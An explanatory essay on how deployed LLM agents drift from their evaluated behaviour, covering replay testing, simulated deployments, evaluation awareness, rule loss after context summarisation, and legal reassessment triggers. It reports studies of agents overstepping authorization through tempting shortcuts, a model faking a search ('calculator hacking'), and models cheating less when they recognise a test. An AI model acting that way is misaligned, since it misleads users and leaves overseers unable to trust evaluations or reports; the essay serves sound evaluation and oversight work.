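An operator can also run the old and new versions side by side, assigning each live request to one of them at random. Apart from chance differences, both versions then get the same mix of requests, even in characteristics that nobody recorded. Each version needs its own copy of the memory, or notes written by one will influence the other. Running the old version is useful even when nobody has changed the agent on purpose. If the old version also behaves differently than it did in its evaluation, the likely cause is a change in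 the requests or the tools, or a change made by the model's provider.

Running two versions side by side exposes customers to an untested version. Replay avoids this by cutting recorded production conversations off at some point and having the new version generate the next action.

### Why replay breaks

Suppose the recorded trace is L-P-R-N and the new agent asks for approval after the policy check. The record contains no reply from a manager, because the old agent never asked for one. The next recorded result is a successful payment, but the new agent hasn't made one. The rest of the trace is therefore useless for testing the new agent.

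To measure how soon this happens, Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, interrupted coding agents 30% and 70% of the way through their runs. Each interrupted run continued in a freshly rebuilt environment, once with the same model and once with a different one. The same-model runs show how much of the difference comes from chance. The two models were small versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. A recorded step counts as valid here if it comes before the first action that differs from the record:

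| Switch | Interrupted at | Valid steps with the same model | Valid steps after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 27% | 3% |
| Small to large | 70% | 63% | 34% |
| Large to small | 30% | 74% | 8% |
| Large to small | 70% | 86% | 39% |

After an early switch, about three quarters of the runs differed from the record at the next action. Gonuguntla also used the second model's own complete runs to predict what would happen after a switch. The predictions were wrong in all five cases where either the predicted or the actual outcome was success, while always predicting failure would have been right in two of them. There were only five such cases because these models solved at most 3% of the tasks. The evidence that actions diverge is stronger, though it comes from one scaffold and two weak models.

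Reweighting can't easily fix a broken replay. A trace's weight is the product of the ratios between the two agents' probabilities at each step. A ratio of 0.8 at each of 50 steps multiplies to about 0.00001, so a few traces end up with nearly all the weight. The old agent may also never have taken the actions the new one prefers.

Rebuilding the environment helps more, because the new agent's tool calls can then produce real results. *Trace2Eval* (2026) describes a method that reconstructs a coding agent's files and software from a recorded trace, replays the original tool calls, and compares the results with the recorded ones. A perfect score shows that the reconstruction reproduces everything the old agent saw, but a file the old agent never opened could still be missing or wrong. Reconstructing files also can't supply the manager's reply.

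### OpenAI's simulated deployments

OpenAI's test of GPT-5.4 Thinking on its predecessor's conversations was part of a larger study, published in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments. Their method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent traffic, and keep each conversation up to that message.
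2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use a language model as a grader to estimate how often each known kind occurs.
5. After the release, apply the same grader to real traffic and compare the rates.

The simulation ends after one reply, so later recorded messages don't have to fit it.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 categories, from hateful content to lying about tool use. They fixed their predictions after the model's release but before looking at the real rates. Across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the accuracy of the forecasts, because some categories are always hundreds of times more common than others, and any forecast that gets these differences roughly right will have a high correlation.

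Predicting changes is harder. Among disallowed-content categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 right. However, for GPT-5.4 the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It beat that assumption in 11 of all 20 categories, but in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method is therefore most useful for larger changes, which are the ones an operator most needs to predict.

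The simulation's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Any gap from the real rates then had to come from the simulated environment, such as tools that behaved differently. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfectly simulated environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

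An operator can use the same kind of run to divide a change between the model and its inputs. Let r(X→Y) be the rate of some behaviour when model X answers conversations from model Y's deployment. For an old model O and a new model N:

r(N→N) − r(O→O) = [r(N→O) − r(O→O)] + [r(N→N) − r(N→O)]

The first bracket compares different models on the same conversations, and the second compares the same model on different conversations. Changing the conversations can have a large effect. In OpenAI's data, the median variation in misbehaviour rates within a single deployment was greater than the median change between consecutive releases, although system prompt updates may explain some of the variation within a deployment.

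Agents with many tools need more elaborate simulation. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers had a language model invent the tools' results. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. GPT-5.4 then tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them; random guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4 also produced the simulated results, so a different judge might notice flaws that it missed. The original session helps less when the new model acts very differently from the original one.

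The researchers list other limits. The forecasts exclude business customers, API traffic and conversations with attached files. They depend on the grader, which can detect intent to deceive only if the model's reasoning reveals it. They also assume that people will use the new model much as they used the old one, which may not hold if the new model has new abilities. Rare failures will probably be missed too, since a simulation of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million.

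Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's logs, so the researchers repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

### TraceDance

A random sample of conversations contains few moments when an agent is likely to go wrong. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) selected such moments from 252,557 sessions of two deployed agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw. A developer describes an unwanted behaviour, such as retrying a failed job without reading the error log. Software finds recorded sessions in which it happened and cuts each one off just before the behaviour occurs. Other models then write the next turn, and three language models grade it from 0 to 5. An average of at least 4 is a pass.

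The researchers built 107 benchmarks with 4,125 such decision points and tested nine models. On average, the models passed 26.7% of the time. They usually wrote a valid tool call (67.9%) but seldom carried out a required check before going ahead (8.1%).

The models repeated the original mistake in only 38.1% of failed responses, which is roughly 28% of all responses. In most of the other failures, they avoided the mistake but didn't handle the situation well enough to pass. The grading is also imperfect, as the three judges agreed with human annotators on 81% of pass-or-fail decisions.

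Because the method grades one turn and executes nothing, it works even for private tools that nobody can rebuild, but it can't show whether an agent would have corrected itself later. The pass rates also don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use, since every case comes from a session that went wrong.

To measure drift, an operator should run both the old and new versions at the same decision points. Comparing the new version with the recorded failures isn't enough, because the old agent failed at each point partly by chance, so even an unchanged agent would probably do better the second time.

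### When the model recognises the test

All these comparisons treat the evaluation as a fair sample of the evaluated agent's behaviour. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the baseline is wrong, and the measured difference has two parts:

measured difference = (deployed agent − evaluated agent in ordinary use) + (evaluated agent in ordinary use − evaluated agent in the test)

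A measured fall between evaluation and deployment can include both drift and an error in the baseline. Suppose the refund agent sought approval for all large orders in its evaluation because it recognised the test, but would have done so for only 90% of real ones. If the deployed rate is 85%, the measured fall is 15 points, of which 10 are baseline error and 5 are drift.

Current models can easily recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 99% to 100% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated deployments. But a model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily behave differently during one, and the evidence on behaviour is mixed.

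*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the clearest example of an effect, from an informal experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable models. The task offered a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and this comparison used one environment, so the exact rates deserve little weight. Still, the line doubled the measured gap between the two versions, from 23 percentage points to 46. Comparing versions on the same test therefore cancels out an error in the baseline only if both versions respond to the test in the same way.

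The error can also go in the other direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' responses to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar production situations. All six did worse in the evaluations. A baseline taken from such evaluations can hide a real decline. If an agent handles 80% of these situations correctly in evaluation and 90% in production, a later fall to 82% in production looks like a 2-point improvement over the evaluation score.

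A model's interpretation of a test's purpose seems to affect its behaviour more than whether it recognises that it is being tested. When Hsu and Arnesen told the agents only that they were being evaluated, performance didn't change significantly. Telling them the evaluation's true objective shifted the results substantially, and telling them a false one shifted the results substantially in the opposite direction. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, a paper presented in 2026, found a related pattern in Qwen3-32B. The model's rate of compliance with requests was 24 to 46 points higher when its reasoning treated them as a test of following instructions than when it treated them as a test of its limits.

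Developers can check whether a model recognises tests by counting how often it mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares this rate in evaluations and in deployment traffic, and finds similar levels except in tests of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) partly separates test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of six open-weight models, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness. The two sets of prompts also differed in subject and style, which may explain some of the difference in internal activity.

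Anthropic uses such internal evidence in its own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about how those choices changed, which an operator would need to know to correct the baseline.

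Running the evaluated configuration on replayed production conversations before release gives a better baseline, because the later comparison with deployment then uses realistic inputs on both sides.

### Long sessions and summarised context

An agent's behaviour can also change within a session, and an evaluation made up of short tasks won't reveal it. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that overstep their authority while pursuing a user's goal, with no attacker involved. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email and the agent searches a manager's mailbox for extra material. Their paper, *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, uses "drift" for this change within a single session, not for a difference between an evaluated and a deployed agent.

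The benchmark has 648 tasks, each designed with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut that breaks the limits. Across 25,207 runs with 13 models, the six that completed the most tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of their runs. Llama-4-Maverick overstepped in only 3%, but it completed only 27% of the tasks. For 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without breaking the limits, so the shortcuts were usually avoidable. Because the tasks are designed to tempt the agent, these rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

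Agents collected too much data mostly in the first half of a run, and tended to go beyond the requested task or use forbidden tools later. If deployed sessions are longer than the evaluation's, they can contain more of these later violations even if the agent hasn't changed. An operator can check for this by comparing runs of similar length.

Long sessions also force the scaffold to shorten the history, usually by having a language model summarise the older part. This is called compaction, and Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether it removes rules that the agent is supposed to follow. Each scenario states a rule early in the conversation, continues with harmless work, and ends with a request that would break the rule. One of the nine rules forbids purchases above $100. The whole experiment comprised 1,323 runs with seven models, and the average violation rates were:

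| What the agent had in its context | Runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| No rule at any point | 47% |
| The full history, including the rule | 0% |
| A summary of the history | 30% |
| A summary, with the rule added back word for word | 0% |

The rate after a summary ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. It rose by 43 percentage points for the purchase limit. It rose most for rules particular to an organisation, by an average of 50 points, compared with 6 for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. An evaluation of general safety could therefore miss the loss of a shop's own approval rule.

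The rule's absence from the summary explains the violations better than the length of the conversation. GLM-5.1 never broke the rules when given a long history without a summary. It broke them in 60% of runs with a summary that left the rule out, and in none once Chen put the rule back. The model that writes the summary also matters. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's.

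Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, which increases the effect. With a 300-word limit, 7% of runs broke the rule, compared with 28% at 15 words. However, repeated summarization raised the violation rate, which reached 78% after four rounds.

Rules in the system message stayed in the model's context because the scaffold didn't summarise that message. Rules stored elsewhere can disappear from the context even when every hash in the configuration manifest matches. To detect this, an operator can log the context that the scaffold sends at each step, check whether it still includes the rule, and compare violation rates by the number of summaries so far.

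This check works only for rules that the operator knows about. In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) propose a more general check, which measures how much each message still helps to predict the reply. It requires no rules or labels, but they haven't tested whether it detects real faults.

### Stored memory and continual learning

Memory carries such effects from one session to the next. Dabas and colleagues found that irrelevant stored preferences made agents choose worse tool parameters. An operator can measure the effect in a deployed agent by running the same requests with the memory from the evaluation and again with the current memory, keeping everything else the same. The agent may write new notes during a run, so the operator has to restore the saved memory before each run. If the behaviour differs from the evaluation only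 with the current memory, deleting or correcting entries may fix it.

That remedy would not be available if the model's weights changed during use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers a coding assistant that learns continually from its users. Some users object when it refuses a request, many for legitimate reasons. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it may gradually refuse less often, even though nobody has attacked it or released a new version. This learning changes the same weights that store its safety training, and nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful lesson.

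The Oxford piece argues from hypothetical cases and acknowledges that continual learning hasn't arrived at scale for frontier models. Its proposals include logs of what the model learned and a limit on how far the model may move from its evaluated state before it must be re-evaluated. Testing more often could create another problem, because a model that learns from all its interactions would also learn from the tests and might get better at passing them without becoming safer. Evaluators could avoid this by testing a copy with frozen weights. If the developer has also kept the weights from the original evaluation, evaluators can run both copies on the same requests and compare them.

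## When does drift invalidate an earlier evaluation?

Whether a change in behaviour matters depends on what the developer concluded from the evaluation. The developer might have concluded that the agent can't break into a bank's network, that it handles 90% of refund requests correctly, or that it never pays more than $100 without approval. These are different kinds of claim, so a change that undermines one may not affect the others.

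### Can, usually and never

| Claim | What it depends on | Changes that threaten it |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | The best result that any available prompt, scaffold and budget would produce | A better scaffold, new tools, more reasoning effort, more attempts |
| What it usually does | Average behaviour on ordinary inputs | A new model, prompt or memory, or a different mix of customers |
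| What it never does | Every trace that could occur | A new tool, wider permissions, a payment route without a check |

Success in an evaluation shows that an agent can do a task, but failure shows only that it didn't in that configuration. Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards once a model can solve half of a set of hacking tasks, and it solves 40% in testing. A better scaffold could raise the score above 50% without changing the model's weights, as a different scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.7's score on GAIA. Extra attempts can have a similar effect. If an agent solves a task 20% of the time and the user can recognise a correct solution, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of including at least one success.

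Comparing logs is a poor way to detect a gain in a capability such as hacking, because ordinary customers don't ask a refund agent to hack anything. The operator should therefore repeat the capability tests whenever the scaffold or tools improve or the budget grows, even if the agent's everyday behaviour looks the same.

No number of clean runs can prove that an agent never takes a certain action, but one confirmed violation disproves it. The best support for such a claim is a gate outside the model that blocks the action. The claim then still holds if the model or prompt changes. If the gate blocks payments, for example, the claim fails as soon as the agent gets a payment tool that bypasses the gate, even if the agent has never used it.

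### The transfer bound

The total variation distance d (half the summed differences between trace probabilities) limits how much the rate of any event can change. Let P and Q be the trace distributions of the evaluated and deployed agents, and let E be any set of traces, such as all those with an unapproved refund above $100. Then:

Q(E) − P(E) = Σ_{t in E} [Q(t) − P(t)] ≤ Σ_{t: Q(t) > P(t)} [Q(t) − P(t)] = d

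The middle step drops the traces in E that became less likely and adds any traces outside E that became more likely, so the sum cannot decrease. The last step holds because each distribution sums to 1, so the total gain in probability equals the total loss, and d is half of their sum. Swapping P and Q gives the same limit on a decrease in the probability of E, so |Q(E) − P(E)| ≤ d.

Even when the overall distance is small, rare harms can become much more common. If the agent broke the approval rule in 0.1% of its evaluation runs and d is 0.05, the deployed rate could be as high as 5.1%. In 1,000 runs, the evaluated agent would break the rule once, and a distance of 0.05 allows up to 50 more runs to change from obeying the rule to breaking it. The same distance is fairly reassuring about common events, since a success rate of 90% couldn't fall below 85%.

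To guarantee a deployed violation rate of at most 0.2%, d would have to be 0.001 or less, and measuring such a small distance is impractical. Even if the refund agent hasn't changed and produces only its two usual sequences, two logs of 1,000 runs each will differ by about 0.017 on average by chance. That average falls to 0.001 only with about 300,000 runs in each log. Counting violations directly takes far fewer runs, about 17,100 per version, to rule out the same increase.

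The bound also covers only events that can be defined using the labels, so a distance calculated without refund amounts puts no limit on unapproved large refunds.

A stronger guarantee holds if no trace has become more than k times as likely. Then Q(E) ≤ k × P(E), so with k = 2 a violation rate of 0.1% could rise to at most 0.2%. But nobody can establish this condition from logs alone, because the deployed agent may do something the evaluated agent never did, and then no k is large enough.

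### ModelPlex: checking that a proof still applies

Engineers who design aircraft and cars have a similar problem, because the machine they build differs from the mathematical description they proved or tested to be safe. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) states that the proof implies safety only as far as the description is adequate.

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, check this while the machine runs. Their example is a water tank that must never overflow. Let x be the current amount of water, m the maximum, f the flow into the tank and ε the longest time between two decisions by the controller. The description says that the water level changes at rate f and that the controller chooses a flow within this range:

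−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

The tank can gain at most fε before the next decision, so it can't exceed m. Suppose the maximum is 10 litres, the tank holds 9.5 and the controller decides at least once a second. The flow may then be at most 0.5 litres per second.

The monitor compares the control software and the water with the description. If the software requests 0.8 litres per second, the monitor rejects the request and starts a fallback action, such as closing the inlet. If the software requests 0.4 litres per second and the tank holds 9.95 litres a second later instead of 9.9, the tank is still safe, but something is wrong, perhaps a leaking valve, and the proof no longer applies. An ordinary overflow monitor would not report this.

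The fallback comes with a guarantee only if there is a known limit to how far the real machine can deviate from the description. Mitsch and Platzer note that no guarantee is possible for a system that could deviate infinitely far.

Several of these conditions fail for a language-model agent:

- An evaluation is a sample of runs, so there is usually no safety proof to carry over.
- Nobody has equations for what customers will write or what a website will return. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to machines whose state is only partly visible, but it still starts from a verified description of the controller and its surroundings.
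- The tank can gain only a litre a second, whereas an agent can empty an account with one tool call.
- A safe fallback may not exist. Holding a refund for an hour does little damage, but stopping halfway through a database migration may do a lot.

The method is more promising for the software around the agent. Suppose a shop has a daily refund budget B and has already paid out s that day. A gate that releases a refund of a dollars only if a ≤ B − s will keep the total within B, whichever model is running, as long as every refund passes through the gate one at a time. The gate limits the damage from drift, but the money can still go to the wrong customers.

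### Stochastic conformance: carrying over a probability

Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, deal with machines that behave partly at random. They give two systems the same input and measure the distance D between the resulting paths Y₁ and Y₂. The systems conform, with tolerance ε and failure probability δ, if:

Pr[D(Y₁, Y₂) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

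Let C be a safety score for a path, such as the smallest gap between a car and an obstacle. The method requires that small changes in the path cause only small changes in the score, so that |C(y₁) − C(y₂)| ≤ H × D(y₁, y₂)^γ for some constants H and γ. If the first system scores at least c with probability 1 − η, then for the second system:

Pr[C(Y₂) ≥ c − Hε^γ] ≥ 1 − δ − η

The proof adds the probability that the first system scores badly to the probability that the two paths are far apart. Suppose one car stays at least 2 metres from an obstacle in 99% of runs, and a modified car stays within half a metre of the first car's path in 95% of paired runs. With H and γ both 1, the modified car stays at least 1.5 metres from the obstacle in at least 94% of runs.

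To find the tolerance, the engineer sorts the distances from k paired runs and takes the one at position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 50 pairs and δ = 5%, this is the 49th smallest. In a test with a simulated car, 50 pairs gave a tolerance of 0.78, which covered 98.7% of new pairs, while 3,000 pairs gave 0.71, which covered 95.2%, so the small sample's result was usable but cautious. The engineer can reuse old runs of the first system, so a modified system may need only a few new runs.

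Agents do not meet the smoothness requirement. A trace that approves order 71 but refunds order 17 breaks the rule, yet it differs from a compliant trace only by two swapped digits. An analyst could define a distance that makes this difference large, but would have to anticipate every such detail. The method also assumes that the engineer knows the distribution of inputs, but customers change their requests and may try to manipulate the agent. Qin and colleagues offer a version for unknown inputs. It tests a grid of possible inputs and assumes that results vary smoothly between them, but no such grid can cover everything a customer might write.

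A random system may also fail to conform to itself. Qin and colleagues prove that two systems with identical distributions can produce paths that are far apart in individual runs. They consider this a reason to prefer path distances over distances between distributions, such as total variation. For agents, this sensitivity to individual runs is a drawback, because repeated runs of an unchanged agent often differ.

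*Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Bonakdarpoor and colleagues, 2020) uses a definition that suits agents better. Two systems conform if they satisfy each rule on a list with nearly the same probability. The result covers only the rules on the list, and Qin and colleagues fairly object that such systems may otherwise behave completely differently. But an operator can still check whether unapproved refunds have become more common by comparing their rates in the two systems, without pairing any runs.

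### Choosing how to respond

An operator who investigates every small difference wastes money, and one who waits for certainty lets faults continue. The cost of a test per release is, on average:

expected cost = (1 − h) × α × K_F + h × β × K_M

Here h is the share of releases with a harmful fault, α and β are the false-alarm and miss rates, K_F is the cost of a false alarm and K_M the cost of a missed fault. Suppose 5% of the refund agent's releases have a fault that lowers its success rate from 90% to 80%. A false alarm costs $1,000 in staff time. A fault costs $5,000 a day, and without an alarm it takes ten days to notice, so a miss costs $50,000. With 214 runs per version, the operator could choose among these settings (costs rounded to $10):

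| False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Cost of false alarms | Cost of missed faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27% | $10 | $680 | $690 |
| 5% | 10% | $50 | $250 | $300 |
| 13% | 4% | $120 | $90 | $210 |
| 20% | 2% | $190 | $50 | $240 |

The conventional 5% significance threshold is too strict here, because a missed fault is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm. A threshold of about 13% minimizes the expected harm. Only 28% of the resulting alarms are real, so the first response to an alarm should be a quick check, such as reading the traces that changed most.

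A similar comparison determines whether to roll back during the investigation. Suppose the investigation takes a day, rolling back for that day costs $2,000, and a real fault costs $5,000 a day. Rolling back is worthwhile if the probability of a real fault is above 2,000/5,000, or 40%. An alarm alone doesn't make a fault that likely, but finding a few mishandled refunds in the traces probably would. If the fault cost $10,000 a day, the threshold would be 20%, and the operator should roll back after every alarm.

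These costs are invented, and a real operator would have to estimate them and check whether the decision changes within a plausible range. The choice of response also depends on what changed:

| Response | When it fits | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | An alarm without a confirmed fault, or a changed component with no visible effect | The prompt's hash has changed, but approvals haven't |
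| Roll back | A fault is likely enough to exceed the threshold, or the agent has broken a rule it must never break | A $250 refund went out without approval |
| Rerun part of the evaluation | The change can affect only some claims | A new search tool requires new tests of lookups and of what the tool lets the agent reach |
| Rerun all of it | The change can affect almost any claim | The shop switches to a new model or gives the agent a new job |

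Rolling back isn't always possible. The provider may have withdrawn the old model, and restoring an old prompt doesn't remove notes the agent has since stored in memory. The operator may then have to restrict the agent's permissions while rerunning the evaluation. Some changes also justify testing even if no alarm has gone off. Anthropic, for example, now promises to test every edit to Claude Code's system prompt.

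### What the law treats as a new system

An operator may also have a legal duty to reassess an agent. As of December 2026, the main triggers in the EU and California are:

| Rules | Trigger | Can a scaffold or tool change alone count? | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Substantial modification | Yes, if the provider didn't plan for it and it affects compliance or the intended purpose | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
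| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds | Yes, if the change is material | Voluntary code; the legal duties behind it began on 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Unclear; developers set their own criteria | Since 1 January 2026 |

Before releasing a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, the provider has to show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as a later change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

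The definition refers to the whole system, so a change can meet it even if the model's weights stay the same. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of "operating system or software architecture" as an example. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) includes external tools, agent scaffolding and revised system prompts among the changes that could affect compliance. This list is a proposal for the Commission's guidelines, which were still in preparation in June 2026. The paper is part of a series supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft.

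A provider can reduce the number of reassessments by describing expected changes in the original assessment. Schnurr notes that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to write that assessment. A new assessment doesn't require repeating every test, because EU product guidance lets a company keep results for aspects that a modification doesn't affect.

A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. So does a company that turns a general-purpose assistant into a tool that ranks job applicants, even if the software stays the same. An ordinary refund agent is probably not high-risk, so these rules wouldn't apply to it.

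Some drift doesn't fit the definition of a substantial modification. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital system that scores patients' risk before surgery gets a planned update. A second system uses those scores to decide when to warn staff that a patient is getting worse, and its warnings become less reliable although nobody has changed it. Possibly neither system has undergone a substantial modification. The Act's post-market monitoring rules fit this problem better. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and to check that it still complies. The article sets no numerical threshold for drift.

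None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus delayed them. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment. The rules will apply to most high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date only after their design changes significantly, so an update to an old agent could bring it under the Act for the first time.

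The code of practice applies to companies that supply the models, and its safety chapter, published in July 2025, covers the most capable models. Signatories agree to update a model's risk report when they have reason to think that their case for accepting its risks has been seriously weakened. The code's examples include giving the model more tools and changing how it is built into AI systems. Following the code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains in its October 2026 update. Enforcement of the underlying duties began on 2 August 2026.

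SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a report before or when they release a new or "substantially modified" model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It defines frontier models as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, as ZwillGen notes.

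SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Large developers have to publish how they decide whether a modification is substantial, and they could include scaffold and tool changes in their criteria or leave them out. The compute threshold counts later training but doesn't mention scaffolds or tools, which suggests a focus on the trained model. But the law defines an AI model broadly, as an "engineered or machine-based system", and its definition of catastrophic risk can include harm that a model causes together with other software. A shop that builds its refund agent on another company's model has no reporting duty under SB 53, however much it changes the agent.
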